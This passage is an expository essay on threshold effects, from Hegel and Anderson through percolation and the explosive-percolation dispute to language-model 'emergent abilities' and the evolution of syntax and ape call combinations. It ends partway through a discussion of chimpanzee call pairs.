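# Threshold effects: when gradual increases produce new abilities

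## What a threshold effect is and how an apparent jump is tested

A threshold effect occurs when a quantity rises steadily and an ability appears over a short stretch of that rise. Researchers have reported such effects in networks that gain links at random, in animal signals, in children's memory and speech, in the growth of human culture and, more recently, in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The graphs look similar, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. The causes can be quite different, and sometimes the steep climb comes from how researchers measured the ability.

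Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the average jump improves by one centimetre a week, and single jumps vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three centimetres. The athlete clears the hurdle in about 2% of jumps when the average is 94 centimetres, 16% at 97, 50% at 100, 84% at 103 and 98% at 106. Over those twelve weeks, a steady gain of twelve centimetres takes the athlete from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

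In this example, the amount of training is the control variable, the quantity that somebody raises gradually. The chance of clearing the hurdle is the outcome measure, the number that records whether, or how far, the ability is present. The threshold is the value or narrow range of the control variable at which the ability appears, here the weeks around when the average jump reaches a metre. A coach who recorded the height of each jump instead of whether it cleared the hurdle would have used a different outcome measure and found no threshold.

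### Where the idea comes from

In *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the example of water, which stays liquid as its temperature changes until, at a certain point, it turns to steam or ice. He compared this to old Greek puzzles, such as whether one more grain makes a heap of wheat, and to the story of a peasant who kept adding ounces to a donkey's load until the animal sank under it. In *Science of Logic*, he called the change of quality a "leap" and described a "nodal line", a scale of quantity with points where one quality gives way to another.

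In *Dialectics of Nature*, Friedrich Engels turned this into a law of nature. He wrote that the quality of a body changes only when matter or motion is added or removed, by an amount particular to each case. He called freezing and boiling points "nodal points", along with the current at which the platinum wire of a lamp begins to glow. Engels thought the law was most successful in chemistry. A molecule with three oxygen atoms instead of two is ozone, and repeatedly adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms to a simple hydrocarbon eventually produces a solid instead of a gas.

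These examples differ in kind. Boiling is an abrupt physical change. Whether wheat counts as a heap depends on where speakers agree to start using the word, and no single grain changes the wheat itself. The radiation from a hot wire increases smoothly with temperature, and the wire "glows" once enough of that radiation falls in the range that human eyes detect. A law that covers all of these does not explain any of them. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, went further and judged Hegel's whole treatment of the subject invalid because, he argued, Hegel was not entitled to the concept it starts from.

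In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) gave the idea a form that scientists could use. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws. Large collections need laws and concepts of their own. Physicists had every basic law needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

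In one of Anderson's examples, fixed handedness appears as molecules get larger, but no particular molecule marks where it begins. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so chemists have to describe it as having a fixed handedness.

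In Anderson's argument, sudden change comes from phase transitions, which are changes in a system's collective state, such as freezing. These transitions become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, interpret Anderson's "different" as referring to new variables and rules that describe the whole without tracking every part, just as the laws of fluids describe a fluid without tracking each molecule. Such a description can become available without any abrupt change. People use "emergent" to mean either "new" or "sudden", which has caused a good deal of confusion.

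### Four shapes that look alike on a graph

At a true discontinuity, the outcome jumps from one value to another without taking the values in between. At ordinary pressure, a kilogram of water fills about one litre just below 100 °C and about 1,670 litres as steam just above it. The jump appears when volume is plotted against temperature. A plot against the heat supplied would show a gradual rise, because the water turns to steam bit by bit while the temperature stays at 100 °C.

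In a continuous phase transition, a quantity starts to grow at an exact point and increases without a jump. Iron has no magnetisation of its own above about 770 °C, and as it cools below that temperature its magnetisation grows from zero. The giant component of a random network, a connected cluster containing a fixed share of all the nodes, starts the same way.

A crossover is steep but smooth, and it stays smooth however large the system is. It has a middle and no starting point.

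A scoring step arises when the underlying quantity changes gradually but the outcome measure records only whether it has passed a cutoff. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on neural network theory, gives a simple example in which a score grows with the logarithm of a model's size, and a benchmark records 1 if the score passes the cutoff and 0 if it does not.

The table gives an invented example of each shape, with the threshold at 1. The continuous transition follows the square root of the distance beyond 1, and the crossover follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The scoring step records whether a hidden score, equal to half the control variable, exceeds 0.5.

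| Control variable | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True discontinuity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous phase transition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Crossover | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Scoring step, as recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden score under the scoring step | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

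The discontinuity and the scoring step produce identical records, and only the hidden score differs between them. For all four shapes, someone who measured only at 0.80 and 1.20 would have seen little or nothing at the first point and a great deal at the second.

### What grows in a language model

Language models produce some of the curves that are hardest to classify. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position in a text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have many billions of them. Training repeatedly changes the parameters slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations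 this takes, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. "Scale" loosely means the size of the whole effort, measured in parameters, data or compute.

Pretraining loss is the model's average error on this prediction task, measured before later stages such as training it to follow instructions. The error on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30 and one hundredth gives 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the same uncertainty as a guess among ten equally likely tokens.

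Loss falls smoothly and predictably as scale grows. Scores on some tasks have instead stayed near chance and then climbed steeply, but whether these "emergent abilities" appear suddenly is still disputed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Four tests

Zhao distinguishes three possible causes of a reported jump: a scoring effect, a finite-size effect, and the formation of a new internal mechanism. In a finite-size effect, a change that would be perfectly sharp in an infinitely large system appears blurred in a finite one. Zhao holds that the choice of measure or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, and that some jumps reflect real transitions. Examining the curve more closely is not enough to tell which jumps are real.

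The easiest test is to change the outcome measure and record how high the athlete jumps instead of whether the athlete clears the bar. If the finer measure climbs steadily, the jump in the coarse one doesn't require a sudden change in the athlete's ability. Zhao recommends a related check, which is to split a benchmark into easy and hard items. Suppose that over five model sizes the easy half scores 80, 65, 50, 50 and 50 per cent, and the hard half scores 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The average is 50, 50, 50, 57.5 and 65, which stays flat and then rises, although the hard half improved by 15 points at every step.

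The new measure has to track the same ability. A kilogram of water weighs the same on either side of its boiling point, but this is not evidence against boiling. The coarse measure can also still matter when a smooth one exists. Windows on Theory gives the example of a row of coins that must all land heads. With ten coins, raising each coin's chance of heads from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 raises the chance of ten heads from 3 per cent to 11, 35 and 90. Long chains of reasoning behave like this, since one wrong step can spoil the rest, and anyone who needs the answer needs the whole chain. Often nobody knows how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it, which is too late for the smooth measure to predict anything.

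Sampling the control variable more finely guards against mistaking a gap in the data for a jump. Krakauer and colleagues cite a benchmark of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. The apparent jump between the last two models spans a more than thirteenfold increase in size with no measurements in between, so a steady gain of 19 points per doubling would also fit their scores. Evidence this sparse is still common. For example, the results in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) fit a phase transition, but the range of models is too limited for a definite conclusion.

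Measuring at finer intervals can reveal intermediate values, which show that an apparent jump is a gradual change. It cannot prove that a jump is discontinuous, because the change may still be gradual between the two closest measurements. The measurements also have to follow one system at a time. If ten children each master a rule overnight, one child a week, the group average rises by ten percentage points a week, and a graph of that average will not show that each child improved suddenly.

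Physicists tell a phase transition from a crossover by checking whether the change sharpens in larger systems. Near a phase transition, in the form that Zhao gives, the outcome is approximately

A = F((λ − λ_c) · s^(1/ν)),

where λ is the control variable, λ_c the threshold, s the size of the system, F a fixed smooth curve and ν a number characteristic of the transition. The width of the steep part then shrinks in proportion to s^(−1/ν). If ν is 2, a system 100 times larger has a transition ten times narrower. In a crossover the width settles at a constant.

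One example comes from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks. At high enough temperatures, protons and neutrons dissolve into their quarks, and physicists wanted to know whether this is a phase transition. They simulated the change in different volumes and computed the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the system responds to a small disturbance and peaks at the temperature of the change. If the change were discontinuous, the peak would grow in proportion to the volume and become proportionally narrower. *QCD Phase Diagram* (2009) reports that neither the height nor the width of the peak changed over an eightfold range of volumes, so the change is a crossover, a smooth change rather than a phase transition. The method does detect real transitions. In a simpler theory without quarks, the corresponding peak grows in proportion to the volume, as *Lattice QCD* (2014) describes.

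The test does not always give a clear answer. *Finite size scaling study of Nf=4 finite density QCD on the lattice* (2013) reports that the peak grew rapidly with volume at one setting, a sign of a discontinuity. At a neighbouring setting it grew more slowly, and the data could not distinguish a weak discontinuity from a crossover. *Symmetry, Confinement and the phase diagram of QCD* (2009) notes that, strictly speaking, no calculation with finite volume and finite resolution can establish a crossover.

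A transition can also become sharper without any interaction between the parts of a system. Suppose the members of a committee vote independently, each is right 55 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. A committee of 101 is right about 84 per cent of the time, and one of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. If each member is right only 45 per cent of the time, the larger committee is almost always wrong. The larger the committee, the more sharply it changes from mostly wrong to mostly right as its members' accuracy passes 50 per cent.

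The test is also harder to apply to language models, because size is usually the control variable itself. A researcher has to increase something else, such as the variety of training tasks, and compare the curves of small and large networks.

The most demanding test is to find the mechanism and manipulate it. Zhao asks for an internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability, and for evidence that disabling it (ablation) removes the ability. Copying in internal activity from a run where the network succeeded (patching) should then restore the ability. Zhao also wants a simplified mathematical model that predicts where the threshold falls. This evidence shows what an ability depends on, which a performance curve cannot show. It doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly, because a mechanism can form gradually and become useful only near the end. Different mechanisms can also produce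 the same benchmark score under different training data, so a circuit in a small laboratory network is weak evidence about a large commercial one. Outside computing, the test often can't be done. Experimenters can burden a person's working memory for a few minutes, but they have no way to enlarge an ape's working memory and test whether a new ability appears.

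## Percolation: how adding links one at a time creates a giant cluster

Mathematicians know exactly why a random graph has a threshold and can calculate where it falls. The graph begins as a large number of unconnected nodes, and links are added one at a time between random pairs. Around 1960, the Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out that the clusters stay small until the network has half as many links as nodes, when a giant component begins to form. This is the simplest example of percolation, the formation of a connected cluster that spans a network.

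The control variable is c, the average number of links attached to each node. Every link has two ends, so a network with half as many links as nodes has c = 1. The outcome is S, the share of nodes in the giant component.

### The giant-component equation

A node is outside the giant component if it has no link to any node inside it. In a network of n nodes, a given node links to any particular other node with probability c/(n − 1), and that other node is inside the giant component with probability S. The chance that none of the n − 1 other nodes provides a way in is therefore (1 − cS/(n − 1))^(n − 1), which approaches e^(−cS) as n grows. The share of nodes outside is also 1 − S, so

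S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. Plotted against S, the right-hand side starts at zero with slope c and then bends downwards, so it meets the left-hand side again only if it starts out steeper, which requires c > 1. The table gives the resulting share and S², the chance that two randomly chosen nodes can reach each other through the giant component.

| Links per node, c | 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
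|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the giant component, S | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Chance that two nodes connect, S² | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

A search that follows links outwards from a random node shows why the threshold is at 1. Each node reached leads on average to c new ones, so below the threshold the search finds an average of 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) nodes. That is 2 nodes at c = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At c = 1 the sum has no finite limit. Above 1 the search has probability S of never running out of new nodes.

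Just above the threshold, at c = 1.01, each node leads to barely more than one new node on average, and about 98% of searches still end early. S therefore rises from zero instead of jumping. For small S, the equation reduces to S ≈ 2(c − 1)/c², so S rises at a rate of about 2 per unit of c immediately above the threshold, compared with 0 immediately below it. The curve has a corner at c = 1 but no gap, so the transition is continuous.

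### Why a function can still appear suddenly

In a network of a million nodes, the largest cluster has roughly 500 nodes at c = 0.9 (450,000 links) and about 176,000 at c = 1.1 (550,000 links). Adding 22% more links therefore increases the maximum number of nodes a message can reach about 350-fold. If we measure only whether a message can reach, say, a thousandth of the network, the answer changes from no to yes almost immediately after the threshold.

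D'Souza and Nagler (2015) point out in their review *Explosive Percolation* that an airline network or the internet is useful only if a large fraction of its nodes can reach one another. For a virus, the same transition to a giant cluster separates small, contained outbreaks from an epidemic.

The same network has different thresholds for different functions. A message can reach every node only if no node is without links. A fraction e^(−c) of the nodes has no links, so in a network of a million nodes c has to reach about 13.8, a value that rises with the logarithm of the network's size. "The network is connected" can therefore mean either that a giant component has formed, which happens at c = 1, or that every node can be reached, which in a large network requires a much higher c.

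In a finite network, the giant cluster also has no exact starting point. At c = 1 the largest cluster contains on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, or about 10% of a network of 1,000 nodes, 1% of a network of a million and 0.1% of a network of a billion. The range of c over which the corner looks rounded shrinks at the same rate as this percentage, n^(−1/3), which is the finite-size formula given earlier with ν = 3. With 1,000 nodes, the change is spread over a range of c about 0.1 wide, and the graph would be hard to distinguish from a crossover.

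### Lattices and the effect of structure

In a random graph any node can link to any other, whereas in lattice percolation the nodes sit on a regular grid and only neighbours can link. Each possible link is present with probability p, and an infinite cluster appears when p passes a threshold. A variant leaves all the links in place and keeps each node with probability p.

| Lattice | Neighbours per node | Threshold for links | Threshold for nodes | Open links per node at the link threshold |
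|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.653 | 0.697 | 1.96 |
| Square | 4 | 0.500 | 0.593 | 2.00 |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.347 | 0.500 | 2.08 |
| Simple cubic | 6 | 0.249 | 0.312 | 1.49 |

On a square grid, the chance that a message can cross from the top edge to the bottom along open links follows an S-shaped curve as p, the probability that each link is open, increases. The curve is steeper for larger grids, and in the infinite limit it becomes a step from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5. The share of nodes that belong to the infinite cluster, and so can be reached by a message spreading within it, also starts to rise from zero at that point, but it rises continuously.

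The triangular and cubic lattices both have six neighbours per node but quite different thresholds. In the flat triangular lattice, links more often lead back to nodes that the search has already reached, and these links don't enlarge the cluster. This happens less in the cubic lattice, where the search can spread in three dimensions. Short loops are so rare in a large random graph that the threshold is an average of one link per node. A single chain of nodes is the opposite extreme, with a threshold of p = 1, because one missing link cuts the path.

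The threshold is lower when links are spread unevenly among nodes. Suppose 4% of nodes have ten links each, 40% have one and the rest have none, with the links otherwise placed at random. The average is only 0.8 links per node, yet a giant component forms. Half of all link ends belong to the well-connected nodes, so following a link leads to nine further links half the time and to none otherwise. The average is 4.5 further links, well above the one needed for a giant component.

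Easo and Hutchcroft (2023), in *The critical percolation probability is local*, proved that nearby structure determines the threshold in infinite networks where every node has the same surroundings, except those that are essentially chains. For example, a tall stack of square grids, with each grid joined to the next and the top joined back to the bottom, has the same nearby structure as a cubic lattice. As the number of layers grows, its threshold approaches the cubic lattice's 0.249. Quanta Magazine (2023) compares networks' different thresholds to the different melting points of materials.

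Until 2026 nobody had proved that the infinite cluster starts from zero on an ordinary three-dimensional lattice. According to Gouéré's *On the proof of the Kozma-Nitzan conjecture* (2026), mathematicians had settled the question only for two dimensions and for eleven or more. AI systems supplied the missing step, an inequality about a node s, a target t and any set of nodes A. The chance that s connects to both A and t is at least the chance that s connects to A, multiplied by the chance that t connects to the node in A least likely to reach it. Kozma and Nitzan had already shown that this inequality would rule out an infinite cluster exactly at the threshold in every dimension from two up. *Continuity of the phase transition for long-range Bernoulli percolation with exponential decay* (2026) credits Anthropic with the result and OpenAI with an extension to a much wider class of networks.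 *No infinite cluster at criticality for long-range percolation with fast-decaying interactions* (2026) cites a computer-checked version.

Percolation can also be discontinuous. The same paper cites work showing that the infinite cluster's share jumps in a chain where the probability of a long-range link falls with the square of the distance.

### The dispute over explosive percolation

At a workshop in 2000, the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether a small amount of choice could move the random graph's threshold. At each step, two possible links are drawn at random and only one is added. The "product rule" multiplies the sizes of the two clusters each link would join and adds the link with the smaller product. For example, it chooses a link between two clusters of 2 nodes (a product of 4) over a link between clusters of 3 and 16 nodes (a product of 48). The rule slows the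 growth of large clusters and delays the giant component.

Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer (2009), in *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks*, reported that it also changes the kind of transition. In their simulations of networks with up to about 60 million nodes, the giant component seemed to appear all at once, when the number of links was about 0.888 times the number of nodes (c = 1.78). To test this, they counted the links needed to grow the largest cluster from √n nodes to n/2. It took at most about 2n^(2/3) links, or some 300,000 in the largest networks, while an ordinary random graph of that size needs more than 11 million. As a share of n, the count shrinks towards zero in larger networks, as it would if the transition were a true jump.

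In *Construction and Analysis of Random Networks with Explosive Percolation*, Friedman and Landsberg (2009) accepted the jump and attributed it to a "powder keg", a build-up of medium-sized clusters that together hold a fixed share of the nodes. A few links are then enough to merge them.

But some results didn't fit a discontinuous transition. At the threshold, cluster sizes followed a power law, with no typical size, which *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) notes is a feature of continuous transitions.

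Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, studied a related rule. They drew two nodes and kept the one in the smaller cluster, did the same with two more nodes, and linked the two they had kept. A simulation with 2 billion nodes showed that any jump had to be smaller than 0.05, but couldn't show that there was none. They then wrote equations for the cluster sizes in an infinite network and solved the first million numerically. This lowered the limit to 0.005. The best fit was

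S ∝ δ^0.0555,

where δ is the number of links beyond the threshold, divided by n. The exponent is very close to 1/18. If the constant of proportionality is 1, S is already 0.68 when δ is one thousandth and 0.32 when δ is one billionth. In an ordinary random graph, going one billionth beyond the threshold gives a share of four billionths. On a graph of any normal size, such a curve looks vertical.

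Da Costa and colleagues also used the power law they had observed at the threshold to argue mathematically that the transition had to be continuous. Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, agreed with the conclusion but did not accept the argument as a proof. They objected that da Costa and colleagues had assumed continuity, and had analysed a different rule without showing that the result applied to the product rule. Both objections seem logically right to me, though the numerical work was still good evidence.

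Riordan and Warnke's proof covers every rule that offers a fixed number of randomly chosen nodes at each step and must add a link if they are all in different clusters. It shows that a powder keg cannot build up. Suppose a fixed share of a network's n nodes is in clusters of at least k nodes. Sometimes all the nodes offered are in these clusters, and the rule then has to merge two of them. There are at most n/k such clusters, so a giant cluster must form within a number of steps proportional to n/k.

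That is also too little time for clusters of about k nodes to disappear. Each has a reasonable chance that none of the nodes on offer falls inside it, so a fixed fraction of them survives to the threshold. The clusters can be grouped by size, from 100 to 200 nodes, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and so on. If every group had held a tenth of the network at some time before the threshold, each would still hold some fixed smaller share at the threshold, and with enough groups these shares would add up to more than the whole network. So only a limited number of groups can ever hold a tenth of the network.

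This rules out a jump. With only a small multiple of n/k steps left, clusters smaller than k cannot supply enough nodes for one, so a large share of the network must already be in larger clusters. Few nodes are in clusters just larger than k, so most of that share must be in clusters far larger than k. But clusters that large would have merged into a giant component well before the supposed threshold.

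The proof requires a fixed number of options. If that number grows with the network, even as slowly as log log n, a jump becomes possible. D'Souza and Nagler also describe rules that produce true jumps. One such rule rejects most links that would make a cluster exceed a size cap, and raises the cap only when it has rejected too many links.

### How large simulations misled

D'Souza, who co-wrote the 2009 report, and Nagler later described its evidence as "strong, yet ultimately misleading". The largest jump from adding a single link shrinks as the network grows, but only as n^(−0.065) under the product rule. Making the network ten times larger reduces the jump by 14%, and halving the jump requires a network about 43,000 times larger. Da Costa and colleagues calculated that under their rule, in a network of 10^18 nodes, a single link could still add about a tenth of the nodes to the largest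 cluster.

The 2009 count of links had a related problem. *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble* (Li, Wang and Deng, 2023) gives an estimate of about 0.088 for the product rule's exponent. Assuming a proportionality constant of 1, the giant component in a network of 60 million nodes would reach half the network about 23,000 links after the threshold. The 2009 count at that size was about 300,000 links, so most of it came from finite-size blurring, which hid the true width of the transition.

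Averaging over many runs added to the confusion. *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition* (2010) reports that at the threshold the largest cluster was either small or large, with few sizes in between, which usually indicates a discontinuity. Li and colleagues traced this to differences between runs. The steep rise comes at a slightly different number of links in each run, so at the same number of links, some runs have passed their threshold and others haven't. These differences shrink only as n^(−0.5), while the width of the rise shrinks as n^(−0.74). In a network of a million nodes, the differences are therefore almost 30 times the width of the rise. When Li and colleagues lined up the runs by the moment of their largest jump, the two groups merged into one and the results followed the standard formula for a continuous transition.

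Checking whether a change sharpens in larger systems is therefore less conclusive than it looks, because the trend may not continue beyond the sizes that anyone can simulate. In practice the change can still be a jump, since social networks and the internet have far fewer than 10^18 nodes. D'Souza and Nagler cite a study of Wikipedia's language editions in which large separate groups of articles, each on its own topic, joined up within a few days.

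### When the mathematics applies to a mind or a machine

To explain a new ability by percolation, researchers have to define the nodes and links, and count them without using the ability itself as evidence. The count then has to pass the threshold around the time the ability appears. Counting every connection is a poor choice. A neuron in the human cortex has thousands of connections, and in many artificial networks every unit links to every unit in the next layer before training starts, so both kinds of network have far more than one link per node from early on. The links would have to be scarcer, such as connections strong enough for one neuron to make another fire, or learned associations. Researchers have proposed percolation models of this kind for children's word networks and for trained neural networks.

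The threshold of c = 1 also applies only if links form at random. Learning adds links selectively, which can create hubs that lower the threshold or tight groups that raise it. Researchers therefore have to measure the network's structure to calculate its threshold. In a network of only 300 words, the change would be spread over a range of c about 0.15 wide, so percolation would not predict a sudden change.

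Finally, the ability has to depend on connections across most of the network. A giant component lets a signal travel far, but it does not explain what the network does with the signal. Removing links at random can test this dependence, because in ordinary percolation the giant component breaks up at the same value of c at which it formed. If an ability survives when the number of links falls well below that threshold, it does not depend on the giant component. Nagler lists the nervous system among the networks that need large-scale connection and cites work on percolation in living neural networks by Breskin and colleagues (2006).

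## Combining signals: when a growing set of messages makes syntax pay

Ten nouns and ten verbs, joined in pairs such as "lion runs", can name 100 events with 20 words. Using a separate signal for each event would take 100 signals. In *Language's place in nature*, Stumpf gives the example of a smaller world, where a lion and a zebra each run or sleep. Naming these four events takes two nouns and two verbs, so grammar saves nothing. In general, n nouns and n verbs name n² events with 2n words.

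Longer strings multiply the possibilities much faster. A vocabulary of V words allows V^L strings of L words.

| Vocabulary | 2-word strings | 3-word strings | 5-word strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 102,400,000 |

These numbers grow quickly but smoothly with the vocabulary, so none of them has a threshold. Most of the strings are also useless. Ten nouns and ten verbs allow 400 two-word strings, but only 100 of them put a noun before a verb. If syntax has a threshold, it must come from something other than the number of possible strings.

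### How a shortage of learning creates a threshold

Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, found one in the way people learn words. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, give the mathematics. Everybody in the model starts life knowing no words and has b occasions to learn one from somebody else. On each occasion the learner memorises the word with probability q. If a word makes up a share φ of all the words spoken, one person who knows it will pass it on to an average of

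R = bqφ

others while it is still rare. A word with R below 1 dies out. Above 1, it spreads until a share 1 − 1/R of the population knows it. This is nearly the same threshold as for the giant component of a random graph, and here too the share rises from zero without a jump.

If all words are equally common, a population can keep at most bq of them. In real languages a few words are very common and most are rare, so a large vocabulary takes more learning occasions to maintain. Plotkin and Nowak calculate that if people memorise a word one time in ten, a language of 100 words takes about 5,000 learning occasions per person, and one of 10,000 words takes about a million.

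The model then compares a population in which every event has its own signal with one in which people learn nouns and verbs, splitting their learning occasions equally between the two. People in the second population memorise a word with a slightly lower probability, q_s, because they also have to learn whether it is a noun or a verb. In both populations, people gain fitness when they communicate correctly about an event that matters.

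Suppose there are n objects and n actions, and a fraction p of the n² combinations matter, all equally often. The whole-event signals have to share the available learning among pn² events, so the proportion of people who don't know a given signal is

pn²/(bq).

In the other population there are only 2n words to learn, but a speaker needs two of them for each event. The proportion who lack at least one of the two is about

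3n/(bq_s).

The gap in people's knowledge grows with the square of n for whole-event signals and only in proportion to n for words. Combining words therefore becomes the better system when

n > 3q/(pq_s).

If every combination matters and both kinds of signal are equally easy to learn, the threshold is three nouns and three verbs, slightly more than the two of each at which the number of words equals the number of combinations. Syntax helps only if pn, the number of relevant events in which a typical word appears, exceeds about three. If lions only run and zebras only sleep, syntax has no advantage, however many animals there are.

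The table uses invented values: bq is 10,000, q_s is nine tenths of q, and one combination in ten matters. These values give a threshold of about 33.

| Nouns (and verbs), n | 10 | 33 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that matter | 10 | 109 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 16,000 |
| Share who know an event's own signal | 99.9% | 98.9% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Share who know both the noun and the verb | 99.7% | 98.9% | 96.7% | 93.4% | 90.1% | 86.9% |

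The two systems work equally well at the threshold of 33, and at 40 they still differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The direction of natural selection changes at the threshold, but selection is very weak at first. The large differences come later, when there are too many whole-event signals to learn. These signals disappear completely at about 316 nouns, but the change is so abrupt only because the model makes all events equally common. With more realistic frequencies, the signals for rare events would disappear first.

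The ability to understand a new message also exists below the threshold. Someone who has learned two nouns and two verbs from three of the four possible sentences can understand the fourth without having heard it before. A population well above the threshold gets more from the same ability. With 1,000 learning occasions and one word in ten memorised, it can keep 50 nouns and 50 verbs and understand 2,500 sentences, more than the number of learning occasions anyone had.

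The comparison is also between a population in which everybody combines words and one in which nobody does, so the inequality does not show how the first person to combine words would benefit when listeners can't understand the combinations. Plotkin and Nowak suggest that changes in the social life of human ancestors increased the number of events worth talking about. This is plausible, but they have no estimates of n, p or q for any ancestor, so they can't say whether or when the threshold was crossed.

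### The limit on separate sounds

An earlier model by Nowak and David Krakauer (1999) gives a different reason to combine signals. *Survival of the clearest* (Pinker, 2000) explains it using the example of animals that have a different sound, such as a vowel, for every concept. Animals make mistakes in producing and hearing sounds, especially similar ones, so each new vowel makes the existing ones harder to tell apart.

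In one version, the signals lie along a line of length 1, and the similarity of two signals at distance d is e^(−αd). The chance that a listener identifies a signal correctly is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the signals, including itself. Plotkin and Nowak report that the expected number of objects a speaker can convey then never exceeds 1 + α/2, no matter how many signals there are.

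With α = 10, for example, the limit is 6. Two signals at opposite ends of the line convey almost exactly 2 objects, six evenly spaced signals convey 4.8, and eleven convey 5.6. With 101 signals, the total rises only to 5.7, and listeners understand a signal less than 6% of the time on average. If some objects matter more than others, adding signals can do harm, because a listener may confuse the signal for a leopard with one for something trivial. Plotkin and Nowak think this helps explain why vervet monkeys have only a handful of calls.

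Joining sounds into words removes the limit. The six sounds in the example make 36 two-sound words, which convey about 23 objects, and 216 three-sound words, which convey about 111. Listeners would misunderstand nearly half of the three-sound words, but a language can avoid this by using only words that sound very different from each other.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that as words get longer, their number can grow exponentially while the chance of error falls towards zero, provided that the number grows more slowly than a limit set by the noise. With two sounds that listeners confuse 10% of the time, the limit for words of L sounds is about 2^(0.53L). Wolfowitz proved in 1961 that if the number of words grows faster than this limit, the chance of error instead approaches one. This is a true threshold, and it sharpens as words get longer. But it limits how many words of a given length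 a language can have, and doesn't imply that language appeared suddenly.

Real languages rely on combination. Crockford, Wittig and Girard-Buttoz (2026) report in *Utterance evolution*, a review of animal signalling, that most languages use fewer than 50 distinct speech sounds, which overlaps with the repertoire sizes of other primates. Plotkin and Nowak estimate that their readers know about 50,000 words.

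### What apes and birds combine

Many animals combine calls, but most species have only a few combinations, usually of two calls and usually about predators. Two studies from 2025 report much more extensive combining in apes.

*Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) reports on a study of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. "Compositionality" means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. It is trivial if the meanings add up, as in "blond dancer", which means someone who is blond and dances. It is nontrivial if one part changes the meaning of the other, as in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who dances.

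Berthet recorded bonobos for 400 hours and filled in a 336-item checklist on the circumstances of each call (The New York Times, 2025). The researchers used the checklists to place the calls on a map, with calls from similar circumstances close together. Of 16 frequent pairs of calls, most lay near both of their component calls, and four lay further away. One of the four combines a high hoot, which bonobos usually give to attract distant listeners, with a low hoot, which they give when excited. Together the calls may be an appeal for help. Berthet and colleagues classify all four pairs as compositional and three as nontrivial.

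The dataset is modest for so many features. The New York Times reports 567 single calls and 425 pairs, whereas *Structure without semantics*, a critique of the study, counts 735 observations, of which 170 are pairs. Even if all 170 pairs belonged to the 16 frequent kinds, each kind would have only about 11 examples on average. The critique concludes that the data contain no evidence of compositionality. The researchers also inferred the calls' meanings from the callers' circumstances. A scientist who had supervised two of them told Science Media Centre Spain that someone would eventually have to check the proposed dictionary with the bonobos themselves.

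In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,323 utterances (3,589 single calls and 734 pairs) from 53 wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast. They chose the 16 kinds of pair that at least ten individuals had produced. For each call and pair, they estimated how often it occurred in each of 22 kinds of event, such as feeding or resting, and measured the distance between these profiles. A distance of 0 means identical use. Two calls are about 1.41 apart if each occurs in only one kind of event and that kind is different for each call.

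The pairs changed the use of their component calls in several ways:

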